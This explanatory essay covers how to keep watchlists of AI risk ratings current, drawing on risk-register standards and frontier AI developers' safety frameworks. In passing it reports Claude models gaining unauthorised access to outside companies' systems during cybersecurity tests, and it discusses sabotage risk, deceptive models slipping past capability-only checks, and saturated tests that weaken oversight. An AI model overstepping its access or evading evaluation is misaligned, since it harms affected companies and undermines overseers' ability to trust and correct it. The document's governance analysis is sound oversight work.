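# Keeping a watchlist of AI risk indicators current without copying old judgments forward

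## What a risk watchlist records and what an unchanged entry can mean

A watchlist of AI risk indicators records signs that AI is becoming more or less dangerous, each with a rating that the list's keepers periodically review and reissue. People use these ratings to make decisions, such as whether to release a model or how much to spend on defences. Most ratings stay the same from one issue to the next. If a rating is "low" in both June and July, readers usually cannot tell whether someone re-examined the evidence or copied the previous rating.

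Each *entry* on the watchlist holds an indicator, its rating, the evidence and the dates. An *indicator* is something observable whose change would bear on how large a risk is, such as the share of a fixed set of hacking exercises that the best public AI model completes without help. The *rating* is a judgment, given as a probability or a level such as "low". The *evidence* is whatever the rater relied on, such as test results, incident reports or surveys of experts. Indicators are easy to confuse with ratings, but the share of exercises solved is a measurement, and it is one of several grounds for a judgment such as "moderate risk of a serious AI-run cyberattack".

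Several kinds of published document resemble a risk watchlist. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) introduces a list of 95 national risks that officials score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, keeps a recurring capability tracker. Its update for the last quarter of 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers the abilities of public models that could speed up AI research. Developers' periodic risk reports are another example. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, rated four kinds of catastrophic risk between "very low" and "low" and said it expected to report again every three to six months.

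None of these is quite a watchlist of AI risk indicators. The British register covers all kinds of national emergencies, METR's tracker covers abilities more than dangers, and Anthropic mainly rates its own models and safeguards. There is also little research on keeping AI risk ratings current. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) leaves out monitoring and review to keep its scope manageable. Much of the practical advice comes from older fields.

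A likelihood rating can stay the same even when the likelihood changes a lot. Officials give the pandemic entry in the British register a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5. The 4 means a 5% to 25% chance that a "reasonable worst-case scenario" happens within five years (two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, because those threats change faster). This scenario is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes, and for a pandemic it supposes that up to half the population falls ill. The chance of that happening could rise from 6% to 24% and the rating would still be 4.

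Risk registers often omit the information that would show whether a rating is current. The Australian Department of Finance's *Maintaining an Entity's Risk Profile* (2016) says a simple register typically lists each risk's identifier, description, category, causes, likelihood, impact, existing controls, trend, tolerability, planned measures and owner. It does not include the evidence behind the likelihood rating or the date someone last examined it.

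### Four histories behind the same word

When an entry reads "low" two months in a row, the most ordinary explanation is that someone examined the evidence and found that it had not changed enough to move the rating to another level. Keeping a rating after such an examination is a *reaffirmation*. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". The wording hardly differs, but the February rating came with about 45 pages of argument centred on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, so someone had clearly examined the evidence again. A reader who saw only the two ratings would not know that.

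Evidence can also move in both directions and cancel out. Anthropic's ratings cover both what a model can do and the safeguards around it, so if a model becomes more useful to someone making a chemical weapon while the filters get better at blocking such requests, the rating may not change. The rating is then correct, but it now depends on the filters. The Department of Finance calls such risks "control critical", meaning that they are severe in themselves, are low only because the controls work, and need active monitoring. Averaging can also hide opposite movements. The British register scores conventional attacks on infrastructure as the mean of several scenarios, so a rise in one scenario could offset a fall in another and leave the score unchanged.

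An entry can also stay unchanged because the examination was too weak to detect a change. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the company's tests of autonomy were mostly saturated, meaning models already scored so high that the tests could no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. The rating therefore rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. That is limited evidence, because even a unanimous answer from 16 people picked at random is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about a sixth of their colleagues disagreeing.

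Even a large search can miss serious incidents. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. In August, those transcripts yielded a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then ran a deliberately broad search of some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. "No further incidents found" would have been a true statement after either search, but it was much weaker evidence after the July scan because that scan had missed relevant transcripts.

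People in ordinary review meetings examine entries lightly without meaning to. If a two-hour meeting covers forty entries, each gets three minutes. The Department of Finance advises against going through every risk in one session, because people fall into "compliance behaviours" and skip over the risks that most need attention. The old rating is also usually on the screen, and seeing it pulls the new judgment towards it, which psychologists call anchoring.

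Finally, an unchanged entry may mean that nobody re-examined the evidence. Repeating the previous rating in this way is *carryover*, and it is hard to detect from outside. For example, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) covers 89 risks and includes a table of 11 key changes since the August 2023 edition, only three of which are changes to a score. Readers can't tell which of the nearly 80 other entries officials re-examined and confirmed. The foreword describes the edition as the "first wave of updates" under a new process, which suggests that some entries had not yet been reassessed. New wording doesn't show that an entry was reassessed either, since the editors also updated some passages outside the reassessment.

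The 2025 edition listed no change to the entry on loss of drinking water. In the 2026 edition, the UK government raised the entry's impact score to 5, the maximum, after further analysis pointed to much more significant effects on essential services than officials had anticipated. The 2025 edition had therefore presented a score that was too low in the same way as scores that were right.

A general assurance that risks are under review does not show when officials last examined an entry. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Jarvis (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that all risks in the register "are kept under review". The same sentence appears in a ministerial answer about climate risk, which Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* reproduces. It would be true whether officials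 examined an entry last week or plan to examine it next year.

Copying a rating forward can hide a failed control. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months on 133 million exchanges with contractors. A monthly watchlist that rated the risk "low" on the assumption that the filters were on could have repeated that rating eleven times if nobody checked, even though the assumption was false for all of those exchanges.

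### How fast unexamined ratings age

A hypothetical watchlist has 40 entries, and its keeper reviews it every month. Each entry's *correct* rating, meaning the one that a careful examination of the evidence then available would produce, has a 5% chance of changing in any month. A rating is *stale* when it no longer matches the correct one.

In an average month, the correct rating changes for two of the 40 entries (40 × 0.05). A keeper who checks every entry and makes no mistakes will publish about 38 unchanged, while one who copies the whole list will publish all 40 unchanged. A reader who does not already know which ratings should have changed cannot tell which list was checked.

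Left alone, an entry gets through one month without a change with probability 0.95, through two months with probability 0.95 × 0.95, and through *n* months with probability 0.95^*n*. The chance that it has gone out of date is whatever remains:

1 − 0.95^*n*

If each rating has a 5% chance of going stale each month, the chance that an unexamined rating is stale is 1 − 0.95^6 = 26% after six months and 46% after twelve. If nobody has examined any of the 40 entries, the keeper should expect between ten and eleven stale ratings after six months and about eighteen after twelve.

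The formula assumes that months are independent and that a correct rating, once changed, does not change back. The second assumption may make the list look somewhat worse than it is. If there were only two levels, and every change switched the correct rating from one to the other, some old ratings would become correct again by chance, and the figures would be 23% and 36%.

A reader learns little about whether the keeper still examines an entry from a long run of issues in which it stays unchanged. For example, a reader might begin by thinking it equally likely that the keeper examines the entry every month, without error, or never examines it. The entry is certain to stay unchanged for six issues if the keeper never examines it, but there is a 74% chance of this even if the keeper examines it every month. After six unchanged issues, the reader should therefore raise the probability that nobody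 is examining the entry only from 50% to 58%.

How much any of this matters depends on the monthly rate of change.

| Chance per month that the correct rating changes | Out of date after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 47% | 72% |

If 1% of ratings go out of date each month, a keeper could copy the list forward for six months and do little harm, and readers would have little need to know which of the four histories lay behind a rating. If 10% go out of date each month, a six-month-old rating that nobody has examined has only about an even chance of still being right.

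The 5% is an assumption, and published lists are a poor guide to the true figure. Three score changes among 89 British risks over the 17 months between editions is about 0.2% a month, but that figure depends on how often officials reviewed the risks as well as how often the risks changed. Anthropic's reports suggest a faster rate. In February 2026 the company centred its analysis on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Six months later, the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August centred on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. One change among four ratings in six months is roughly consistent with a 5% monthly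 chance, though four ratings are far too few to estimate a rate from. Anyone who copied the February rating into August would have repeated a judgment centred on a model that was no longer the most important one to assess.

Rapid AI progress also makes superficial checks more likely. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities they track are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Once a test is saturated, the next model will get the same high score however much it has improved.

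### Missing a change, and inventing one

One way a keeper can go wrong is to miss a change. The rating stays "low" after the evidence has come to support "moderate", and people who rely on the list keep acting on the old rating. This happens when the keeper carries the old judgment forward or examines the evidence only lightly.

The other is to change ratings to look diligent. Suppose the keeper of the invented list finds the two real changes in a month, worries that changing only two of 40 entries will look idle, and moves four more by one level. Four of the six changes in that issue now replace a correct rating with a wrong one. Reversing them the next month adds four more changes that reflect no real change. Readers who act on every change waste effort on the false ones, and those who notice the pattern stop paying attention to changes, including the real ones. Judging a keeper by the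 number of ratings that move encourages this.

Which error is worse depends on how the list is used. A false alarm is expensive when a higher rating halts a product release, but a missed change is worse when the list is the only warning anyone will get. A keeper can easily make both errors in the same issue by adjusting the six entries readers care about most and copying the other 34. The adjustments make the issue look up to date, but if the copying goes on for six months, about nine of those 34 ratings will be out of date.

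## Writing entries that show when they are out of date

A watchlist's keeper can help readers spot copied ratings by recording in each entry when someone last examined the evidence and why the rating didn't change. Organizations that publish guidance on risk registers rarely ask for this. They want people to review risks regularly and justify changes, but most don't explain how to record a review that changed nothing.

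### What the guidance requires for an unchanged entry

ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018) is the international standard for managing risk in any kind of organisation. The UK government's *Orange Book* sets risk management principles for government departments, and a companion, the Government Finance Function's *Good Practice Guide* (2021), covers how they report risks. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), or IR 8286, is the US standards agency's guide to cybersecurity risk registers. The PRINCE2 wiki's *Risk register* explains how project managers keep a register under PRINCE2, a method for running projects.

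| Guidance | Review dates | Owner | Trend | Closing an entry | Separates "reviewed" from "changed"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Planned periodic review, but no date field | Yes | Not required | No rule | No |
| Orange Book and its Government Finance Function companion | Reports at least quarterly, each giving the period it covers | Yes | Reports should show trends | Needs a written rationale | No |
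| NIST IR 8286 | None in the register; last and next assessment in an optional separate record | Yes | No field | Yearly review of what to archive | Only in the separate record |
| PRINCE2 | Regular updates, and a review at the end of each project stage | Yes | Considered at the end of each stage | Whole register archived when the project ends | No |

If an organisation cannot reduce a risk, or has not reduced it enough, ISO asks it to record the risk and keep it "under ongoing review". An organisation can do this without recording when it last reviewed the risk. Ministers' assurances about the National Risk Register had the same problem. ISO asks for plans for reducing a risk to include the expected completion date of each action, but it does not ask for a date on the rating. ISO is preparing a third edition of the standard and has finished collecting comments on the committee draft.

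Under the UK Government Finance Function's guide, staff who want to close a risk, merge it with another or move it up or down the management chain should give a rationale and name a senior leader or body that supports the proposal. They don't need a reason to leave a risk unchanged, so that is the easiest choice for anyone who is unsure. Readers of the report can't tell whether staff left a risk alone after careful thought or because they were unsure. The guide also asks for a "continuous narrative" in which each report builds on earlier ones. This helps readers follow a risk over time, but it also encourages staff to start from last quarter's text.

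NIST comes closest to solving the problem. Its template for a risk register has twelve fields, and none of them is a date. But NIST suggests backing the register with a more detailed record of each risk, which may include the assumptions behind the assessment and the dates of the last and next assessments. If that record dates the last assessment to November and the rating has not changed since May, someone evidently reviewed the rating in November and kept it. However, the detailed record is optional, and a manager who sees only the register won't see the dates.

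Even a date field can be ambiguous. A companion volume, NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), includes a "Current status date" field in its template for the detailed record. One person might enter the day the status last changed, and another the day someone last confirmed it.

HSE's *Excel Risk Register* (2018), the instructions for the Irish health service's register, has a worse problem because it defines "Risk Review Date" in two ways. A heading defines it as the day a risk is due for reassessment, while a step under that heading defines it as the day of the most recent review. If the field contains 1 March and a manager opens the file on 1 June, the manager can't tell whether the rating was last reviewed three months ago or is three months overdue for reassessment.

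The HSE spreadsheet handles actions better than ratings. When an action passes its due date without a completion date, the spreadsheet automatically marks it "Overdue". The instructions for the review date only cover typing it in. Staff also click a button to show whether each rating has increased, decreased or not changed since the last report. "No change" is always accurate for a copied rating, because the button compares only the two ratings, not the evidence behind them.

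Entries also go out of date when they stop being worth tracking. Saylor Academy's *Risk Register*, which reproduces guidance from the Praxis Framework, treats every risk as active by default. The owner may close a risk if its probability or impact has fallen greatly and the organisation accepts the remaining risk, if work has moved past the cause, or if the event has happened and people have dealt with it. NIST recommends searching each year for risks to archive, documenting that each one is over, and checking the archive for risks that are coming back.

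Publishing the reason for closing an entry helps readers check whether it should be reopened. According to Defence Online (2026), the UK government removed disruption to Russian gas supplies from its 2026 register because the country had reduced its dependence on Russian gas. Readers can therefore see that the entry should return if the UK becomes dependent on Russian gas again.

Keepers of an AI watchlist will often close entries for the opposite reason, because the thing they were watching for has happened. An entry on whether any public model can complete a certain set of hacking exercises is no longer useful once a model completes them all. The keeper should record that the entry closed because the answer was yes, and open a new one on whatever danger follows. Otherwise, readers who notice the entry is gone may think the risk went away.

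### What happens to registers in practice

Organisations have long had plenty of advice about reviewing risk registers. In the 2004 edition of the Orange Book, HM Treasury wrote that all government organisations now had basic risk management processes, so the main challenge had become "ongoing review and improvement". The National Audit Office's *Overcoming challenges to managing risks in government* (2023) lists a revised Orange Book in February 2020 and another new edition in May 2023, along with separate guidance on skills and on portfolios of projects.

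There are far fewer good counts of how many registers go unreviewed and for how long, and far fewer studies of why people stop updating them. Much of what practitioners write on the subject is opinion illustrated with invented cases, which can show how a register fails but not how often.

Majid Mumtaz, an internal auditor writing in April 2026, describes one such case at a luxury hotel, where the register's entry on food safety reads "medium" for likelihood, "high" for impact and "controls in place". The audit committee reviews the register and internal auditors test the controls every quarter. Then 40 people fall ill after a catered event. The kitchen has no record of how the food was cooled, and the supervisor joined the company six days earlier. Mumtaz argues that every entry is written on the assumption that the people in place know what the controls are and have time to carry them out.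 Organizations typically review their registers once or twice a year, which is too slow for a kitchen whose staff change every few weeks.

The hotel's entry should have stated what the rating depended on, such as "every shift supervisor has completed food safety training", which someone could have checked that week. A recent review date would not have helped, because the entry was already up to date by any ordinary standard.

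The UN Development Programme's *Monitoring and review* gives a similar example. A project team takes steps to reduce the risk of poor data quality, then lowers its estimate of the chance to between 20% and 40%. The team monitors the risk for a year and sees no significant change. Early in the second year, the risk's owner notices weaknesses in reporting, and the team finds that the share of trained data collectors has fallen sharply in some regions.

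The process worked in this example: the owner noticed a problem and the team investigated. But the warning came from faulty reports, after the number of trained collectors had already fallen. If the entry had listed that number as something the rating relied on, the team could have checked it each quarter and might have found the problem before it affected the data.

### From a fixed cycle to rolling reassessment

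The UK government used to reassess its national risks on a fixed cycle. With its *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), it moved to what it calls a dynamic process, in which officials reassess risks "on a more regular basis". *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), from BCI, a professional body for people who plan for disruptions, explains that officials can now update a risk whenever evidence or understanding improves.

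This is a sensible change, because officials no longer have to wait for the next round when something happens. But it makes the publication date less informative, because a rating from last month can now appear beside one from last year. Under a fixed cycle, readers could tell from that date roughly when officials had assessed every risk.

In the invented 40-entry watchlist, each correct rating again has a 5% chance of changing in any month. Suppose the keeper examines ten entries every quarter, so each is examined once a year. Just after a quarterly review, ten ratings are new, ten are three months old, ten are six months old and ten are nine months old. The chance that a rating is stale is then 0%, 14%, 26% or 37%, depending on its age, and the keeper should expect about eight stale ratings on the whole list. Readers can tell which ten to trust least if each entry has its own date, but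 not if the only date is on the cover.

Readers of the British register can easily see additions and removals. It grew from 89 risks to 95 and lost at least one entry, so at least seven must be new. Defence Online reported that one of them covers interference in the country's democratic processes. But the published lists of changes leave out the risks that officials reassessed and confirmed. The government could solve this by adding a line such as "last assessed March 2026" to each entry. The public register is a version of a classified assessment, but a month and a year would reveal little about the classified contents.

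When a merger or other event may change a company's credit rating, a rating agency can leave the rating in place but publicly mark it as under review, usually with the direction in which it may move. Agencies commonly aim to decide within about three months. They can miss that target, but anyone who knows when the review began can tell how long it has been open.

When a developer releases a new model and outside testers need six weeks to examine it, the keeper of an AI watchlist could also mark the old rating as under review and give a date for the decision. An entry such as "Low, under review since 9 November, decision due by 21 December" is more honest than presenting the old rating as current or guessing a new one. If 21 December passes without a decision, the entry should show that the review is overdue, because an "under review" mark can be copied forward as easily as a rating.

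### One entry written well and badly

The entry below comes from the invented watchlist, and its figures are made up. The right-hand column describes the same risk the way many ordinary registers do.

| Field | Written well | Written badly |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In the 12 months after the date last examined, an AI system will carry out a cyberattack that causes at least $100 million in damage, with no person directing the individual steps. | AI-enabled cyberattacks |
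| Rating | 8% (low, meaning under 10%) | Low |
| Newest evidence | 14 November 2026: the best public model completed 31 of 50 hacking exercises without help. | Various sources |
| Last examined | 1 December 2026 | Last updated 1 December 2026 |
| Examined by | M. Devlin | Security team |
| Assumptions | Developers' filters against hacking requests are on (confirmed 20 November). The exercises are still hard enough to separate strong models from stronger ones (confirmed 14 November). | Controls in place |
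| What would change the rating | Raise it if a public model completes 40 exercises, or if investigators find that an AI system acting alone caused more than $10 million in damage. Lower it if tests show that current models fail against the ordinary defences of large companies. | Significant developments |
| Reason for no change | The best public model completed 31 exercises, up from 29 in October. Two attacks reported in November used AI, but people directed both. | No significant change |

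**Claim.** "AI-enabled cyberattacks" is only a topic, so it can't turn out to be true or false, and two raters could both write "low" while thinking of quite different events. The well-written claim sets a period, a minimum amount of damage and a limit on human involvement. The period starts on the date last examined, so someone who copies the rating and changes the date is publishing a forecast for a slightly different year, which nobody has assessed.

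**Rating.** The number lets readers see movements within a level, such as a rise from 3% to 8%, that the word "low" hides.

An entry needs separate fields for the date of its newest evidence and the date someone last examined it. Suppose Devlin returns to the entry on 5 January. If there is a new test result, both dates change. If Devlin searches and finds nothing new, only the examination date changes. If nobody looks, neither should change. The badly written entry has a single "last updated" date, which would also change if someone corrected a spelling mistake.

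A widening gap between the dates also shows that the rater is rereading old evidence. If a rater has examined an entry every month for a year and the newest evidence is still eleven months old, examining the entry more often won't help. The keeper needs to find or commission a new test.

The **Examined by** field should name a person who can explain the judgment. Most registers have a field for the risk's owner, but the owner is responsible for managing the risk, may not have looked at the evidence, and may prefer the rating to stay low. A team name is worse, because everyone on the team can assume that someone else did the work.

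**Assumptions.** The keeper can't list every assumption behind a rating. A practical test is to include any whose failure would move the rating to another level. Devlin might put the probability at 15% if the filters were off, so the list should include the assumption that they are on.

ISO wants organisations to document the assumptions behind their analysis, and the Orange Book asks boards to make sure that assumptions are clear enough to challenge. The Department of Finance adds that reviewers should check whether the assumptions still hold. An AI watchlist should go further and date each assumption separately. An undated "filters on" could have stayed on the list for all eleven months in which Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors. If the entry reads "filters on (confirmed 20 November)", someone has to either confirm it again or leave the old date visible. The confirmation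 also has to cover the right thing. For example, a developer's assurance that its public service has filters doesn't establish that they apply to its contractors.

**What would change the rating.** Raters should write these conditions before the evidence arrives, while they have no result to explain away. If a model completes 40 exercises in February, Devlin can't easily decide that 45 was the important number all along. The conditions also let outsiders help, because anyone who sees the result will know that the entry needs attention. NIST similarly suggests reviewing a risk when it approaches the limit an organisation will tolerate.

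Fixed conditions can also make raters complacent. Nobody will foresee every important development. For example, a model might complete only 35 exercises but find a method of attack that the exercises don't cover. Meeting a condition should therefore require a reassessment, but raters should still look for other developments in the meantime.

A good **reason for no change** mentions something that has happened since the previous examination. "31 exercises, up from 29 in October" will look odd if it appears again in March, but "No significant change" can stay in place for years. One or two sentences are enough. When a rating changes, the keeper should record whether the risk changed or only the way of measuring it.

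These fields don't make copying impossible. A careless keeper can still type today's date next to an old judgment, and a dishonest one can invent a reason. But the keeper can reissue the badly written entry every month with a new "last updated" date, and every word will remain roughly true. To pass off the well-written entry as newly examined, the keeper has to put a false date beside a named person and either repeat an old reason or make one up.

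The extra fields take time to maintain. If a proper examination takes fifteen minutes, 40 entries take ten hours, and few people will spend that every month. A keeper with four hours can examine 16 entries and leave the other 24 unchanged, including their dates. Each entry can also carry an expiry date, after which its rating no longer counts as current. Readers can then see which 16 ratings someone has just checked and how old the other 24 are.

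## Deciding how long a rating stands and which new models it covers

Ratings of AI risk go out of date as time passes and as developers release new models. Suppose M. Devlin rates the chance of a serious AI-run cyberattack at 8% on 1 December and nobody looks at the entry again until March. By then the rating is at least three months old, and if a developer released a stronger model in January, the 8% also covers a model that Devlin never examined.

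An expiry date limits how long a rating stands, but it doesn't help with a model that appears the day after a review. An entry therefore also needs *triggers*, which are events that force a review before the expiry date.

Frontier AI developers face both problems with their own findings, because they can't repeat every test each time they adjust a model. Their rules also matter outside the companies, because frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

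Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the timetable for the company's risk reports, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers when Google retests its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's internal standards. Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties, though OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

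| Rules | Longest gap between reports | What forces an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six months | Releasing a model significantly more capable than any whose risks the company has publicly analysed, or finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
| Google | None stated for a model; Google reviews the framework itself at least yearly | A new version with gains that could undermine the case for calling the risk acceptable |
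| OpenAI | A decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models | Good reason to think that the case for calling the risk acceptable no longer holds, for example after a serious incident |
| EU code | Six months for a developer's most capable models, with three exemptions | Much the same as OpenAI's, which follows the code |
| SB 53 | Three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Releasing a new or substantially modified model, which needs its own public report |

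### How long a finding stands

Each of Anthropic's risk reports has a *coverage date*, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The company claims to take evidence into account up to that date. It may add later information but doesn't promise to cover all of it. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July 2026 so that staff could write more thorough reports without working in last-minute changes.

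Readers also benefit from this because they know which date to count from. But the evidence can be older than the publication dates suggest. If Anthropic publishes a report on 30 July with a coverage date of 30 June, and the next report appears on 30 January, then on 29 January the newest complete account is seven months old. At the 5% monthly rate of change assumed for the invented watchlist, a rating of that age has a 30% chance of being stale. A keeper who relies on such a report should count the rating's expiry date from the report's coverage date.

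Anthropic's off-cycle updates fill part of the gap. When the company releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. For a model that only its staff use, it must publish within 30 days of determining that the risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed. If staff use a model for two months before Anthropic makes that determination, the analysis may not appear until the model has been in use for three months.

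Each report must also cover notable changes in safeguards since the last one, including temporary lapses. But a company can only report lapses it knows about, and Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors for eleven months.

Anthropic tried a shorter interval in its first policy, from 2023, which called for comprehensive tests every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter schedule had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of comprehensive testing and improving their methods. According to the company's 2024 review, which is still on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026), the latest round of tests at the time had finished three days late, which gave staff time to improve their *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several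 attempts or prompting it to reason step by step.

Anthropic is explaining its own missed deadline here, and a longer interval is also easier to meet. Still, one would expect hurried testing to leave out some techniques, and Anthropic had little to gain by disclosing the omissions.

Under the EU code, developers update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip an update if the model hasn't changed. A model counts as unchanged only if its capabilities, its tendencies, and the tools and access it has are all the same. OpenAI's version of the exemption mentions only material changes in capabilities. If OpenAI gave a model access to new tools and its scores stayed the same, the code would require an update at the six-month mark, but OpenAI's exemption might let it skip one. OpenAI does promise a separate update if new uses materially increase the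 risk, but the company decides whether they do.

Developers can also skip an update if they will release a more capable model within a month, since it makes little sense to spend weeks reassessing a model that will soon be surpassed. But releases slip, so a keeper who copies this exemption should write down the expected release date and review the old rating if the new model isn't out by then.

The summaries under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services, so they don't help outsiders refresh an entry. A summary filed on time also may not reflect a new assessment, because the duty is only to summarise existing assessments.

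Google instead builds the margin into the test result. Its *critical capability levels* are the levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Google places an *alert threshold* slightly below each one. If a model stays under the alert threshold, its successors should not reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment. If progress makes the margin too small, Google says it may test more often or move the alert thresholds.

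This is a good idea, but its usefulness depends on how soon the next assessment comes, and the framework gives no interval. Google can also change an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level. Sometimes the change will be right because the first threshold was too cautious. A watchlist that uses alert thresholds should keep the old value in the entry, since otherwise the same score could count as an alert in May but not in June.

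### When an old finding covers a new model

Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version of the same model needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or material gains in performance, and Google believes these changes could materially undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable.

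Staff check for gains using what Google calls a material capability change assessment, usually after each new round of training on top of the base model. They look at the version's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. They may also run shortened versions of the tests for dangerous capabilities.

Requiring both parts is reasonable, because a large gain in, say, translation needn't set off a month of bioweapons testing. But general benchmarks can miss a narrow gain in a dangerous skill, and Google says only that it "may" run the shortened dangerous-capability tests. The two-part test also covers only capabilities, so a version that is no more capable but more inclined to deceive its users would pass. Google separately promises periodic assessments of misalignment risk for models that reach a certain level of stealth and situational awareness.

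OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. This includes old models deployed under new conditions. If OpenAI lets customers train a model further, or publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the model), the old finding may no longer apply, even though OpenAI has not changed the model itself.

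When OpenAI has found that a model does not reach its "High" threshold, it ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for models that it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from it, unless there is reason to believe that capability has significantly increased. Distilling means training a model to imitate another, and quantizing means storing a model's numbers less precisely. Both usually reduce ability, so the old finding is a fair guide to the new model. Fine-tuning is further training, which can add ability, so fine-tuned models warrant more scrutiny than the other two kinds.

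The EU code has the most detailed conditions for reuse. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk if all of these hold:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
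- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a developer training three Anthropic models at the same time: Opus (large), Sonnet (medium) and Haiku (small). If the developer can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it can rely on the Opus assessment for Sonnet.

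If a model is similarly safe to its reference model for every identified risk, the developer needn't provide six-monthly updates, hire outside evaluators for it or publish a summary of its report. That comparison has to be sound, because several of the checks that might expose a mistake no longer apply.

Small differences can also add up over several comparisons. If a keeper accepts a 3% gain as negligible and compares each new model with the one before, ten such steps produce a 34% gain (1.03^10 = 1.34) that nobody has assessed. The code mostly prevents this, because a reference model must have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out. A watchlist's keeper should likewise compare each new model with the last one that someone fully examined.

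When a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the assessments it skipped. That is a long time to rely on a finding that no longer holds. If a watchlist's rating for Sonnet is based on its rating for Opus, the keeper should record that link and, on the day the Opus rating changes, mark the Sonnet rating as under review.

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the reports it published with those models, show how a fixed comparison can work. In them, Anthropic said that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It still concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But when it launched Opus 4.5, it had committed to writing a sabotage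 risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it wrote one for Opus 4.6.

Under that commitment, a later model that doesn't clearly exceed Opus 4.5 needs no sabotage report of its own. Because the comparison is always with Opus 4.5, a series of small improvements will eventually require a new report. The stated reason only partly justifies this exemption, though, because a model needs the inclination and the opportunity to sabotage its developer's work as well as the ability. A model no more capable than Opus 4.5 could be less honest, or Anthropic could give it access to more sensitive systems. Under the EU code, the developer would have to consider those differences too.

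A keeper can extend an old rating to a new model with a short note like this: "Also covers Model X, released 12 January. It completed 30 of the 50 hacking exercises, against 31 for the model examined in November. The developer confirmed on 14 January that the same filters are on and that users have no new tools." A note such as "Model X is an incremental update" isn't enough, because it gives only the developer's description of the release.

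Outsiders can check little of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' elicitation with the standard in the EU code. For one developer, it notes that testers varied how much text the model could produce in hacking tests and reported results over five attempts in some tests on weapons of mass destruction. Comparing the techniques that developers report doesn't establish whether they retest often enough. The comparison is also out of date, because it covers models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and developers have since released stronger ones.

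METR's finding that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated is more worrying, because repeating them more often would have added little. Anthropic's policy commits it to hiring a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. That reviewer could confirm whether a report came out on time, but not whether its conclusions were right.

### Calculating an expiry date

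Some indicators, such as METR's *time horizon*, follow a steady enough trend for the keeper to estimate when they will reach a level that matters. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the time horizon as the time that people with relevant expertise typically take to complete tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models was doubling about every seven months. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest time horizon of a public model at 27 hours.

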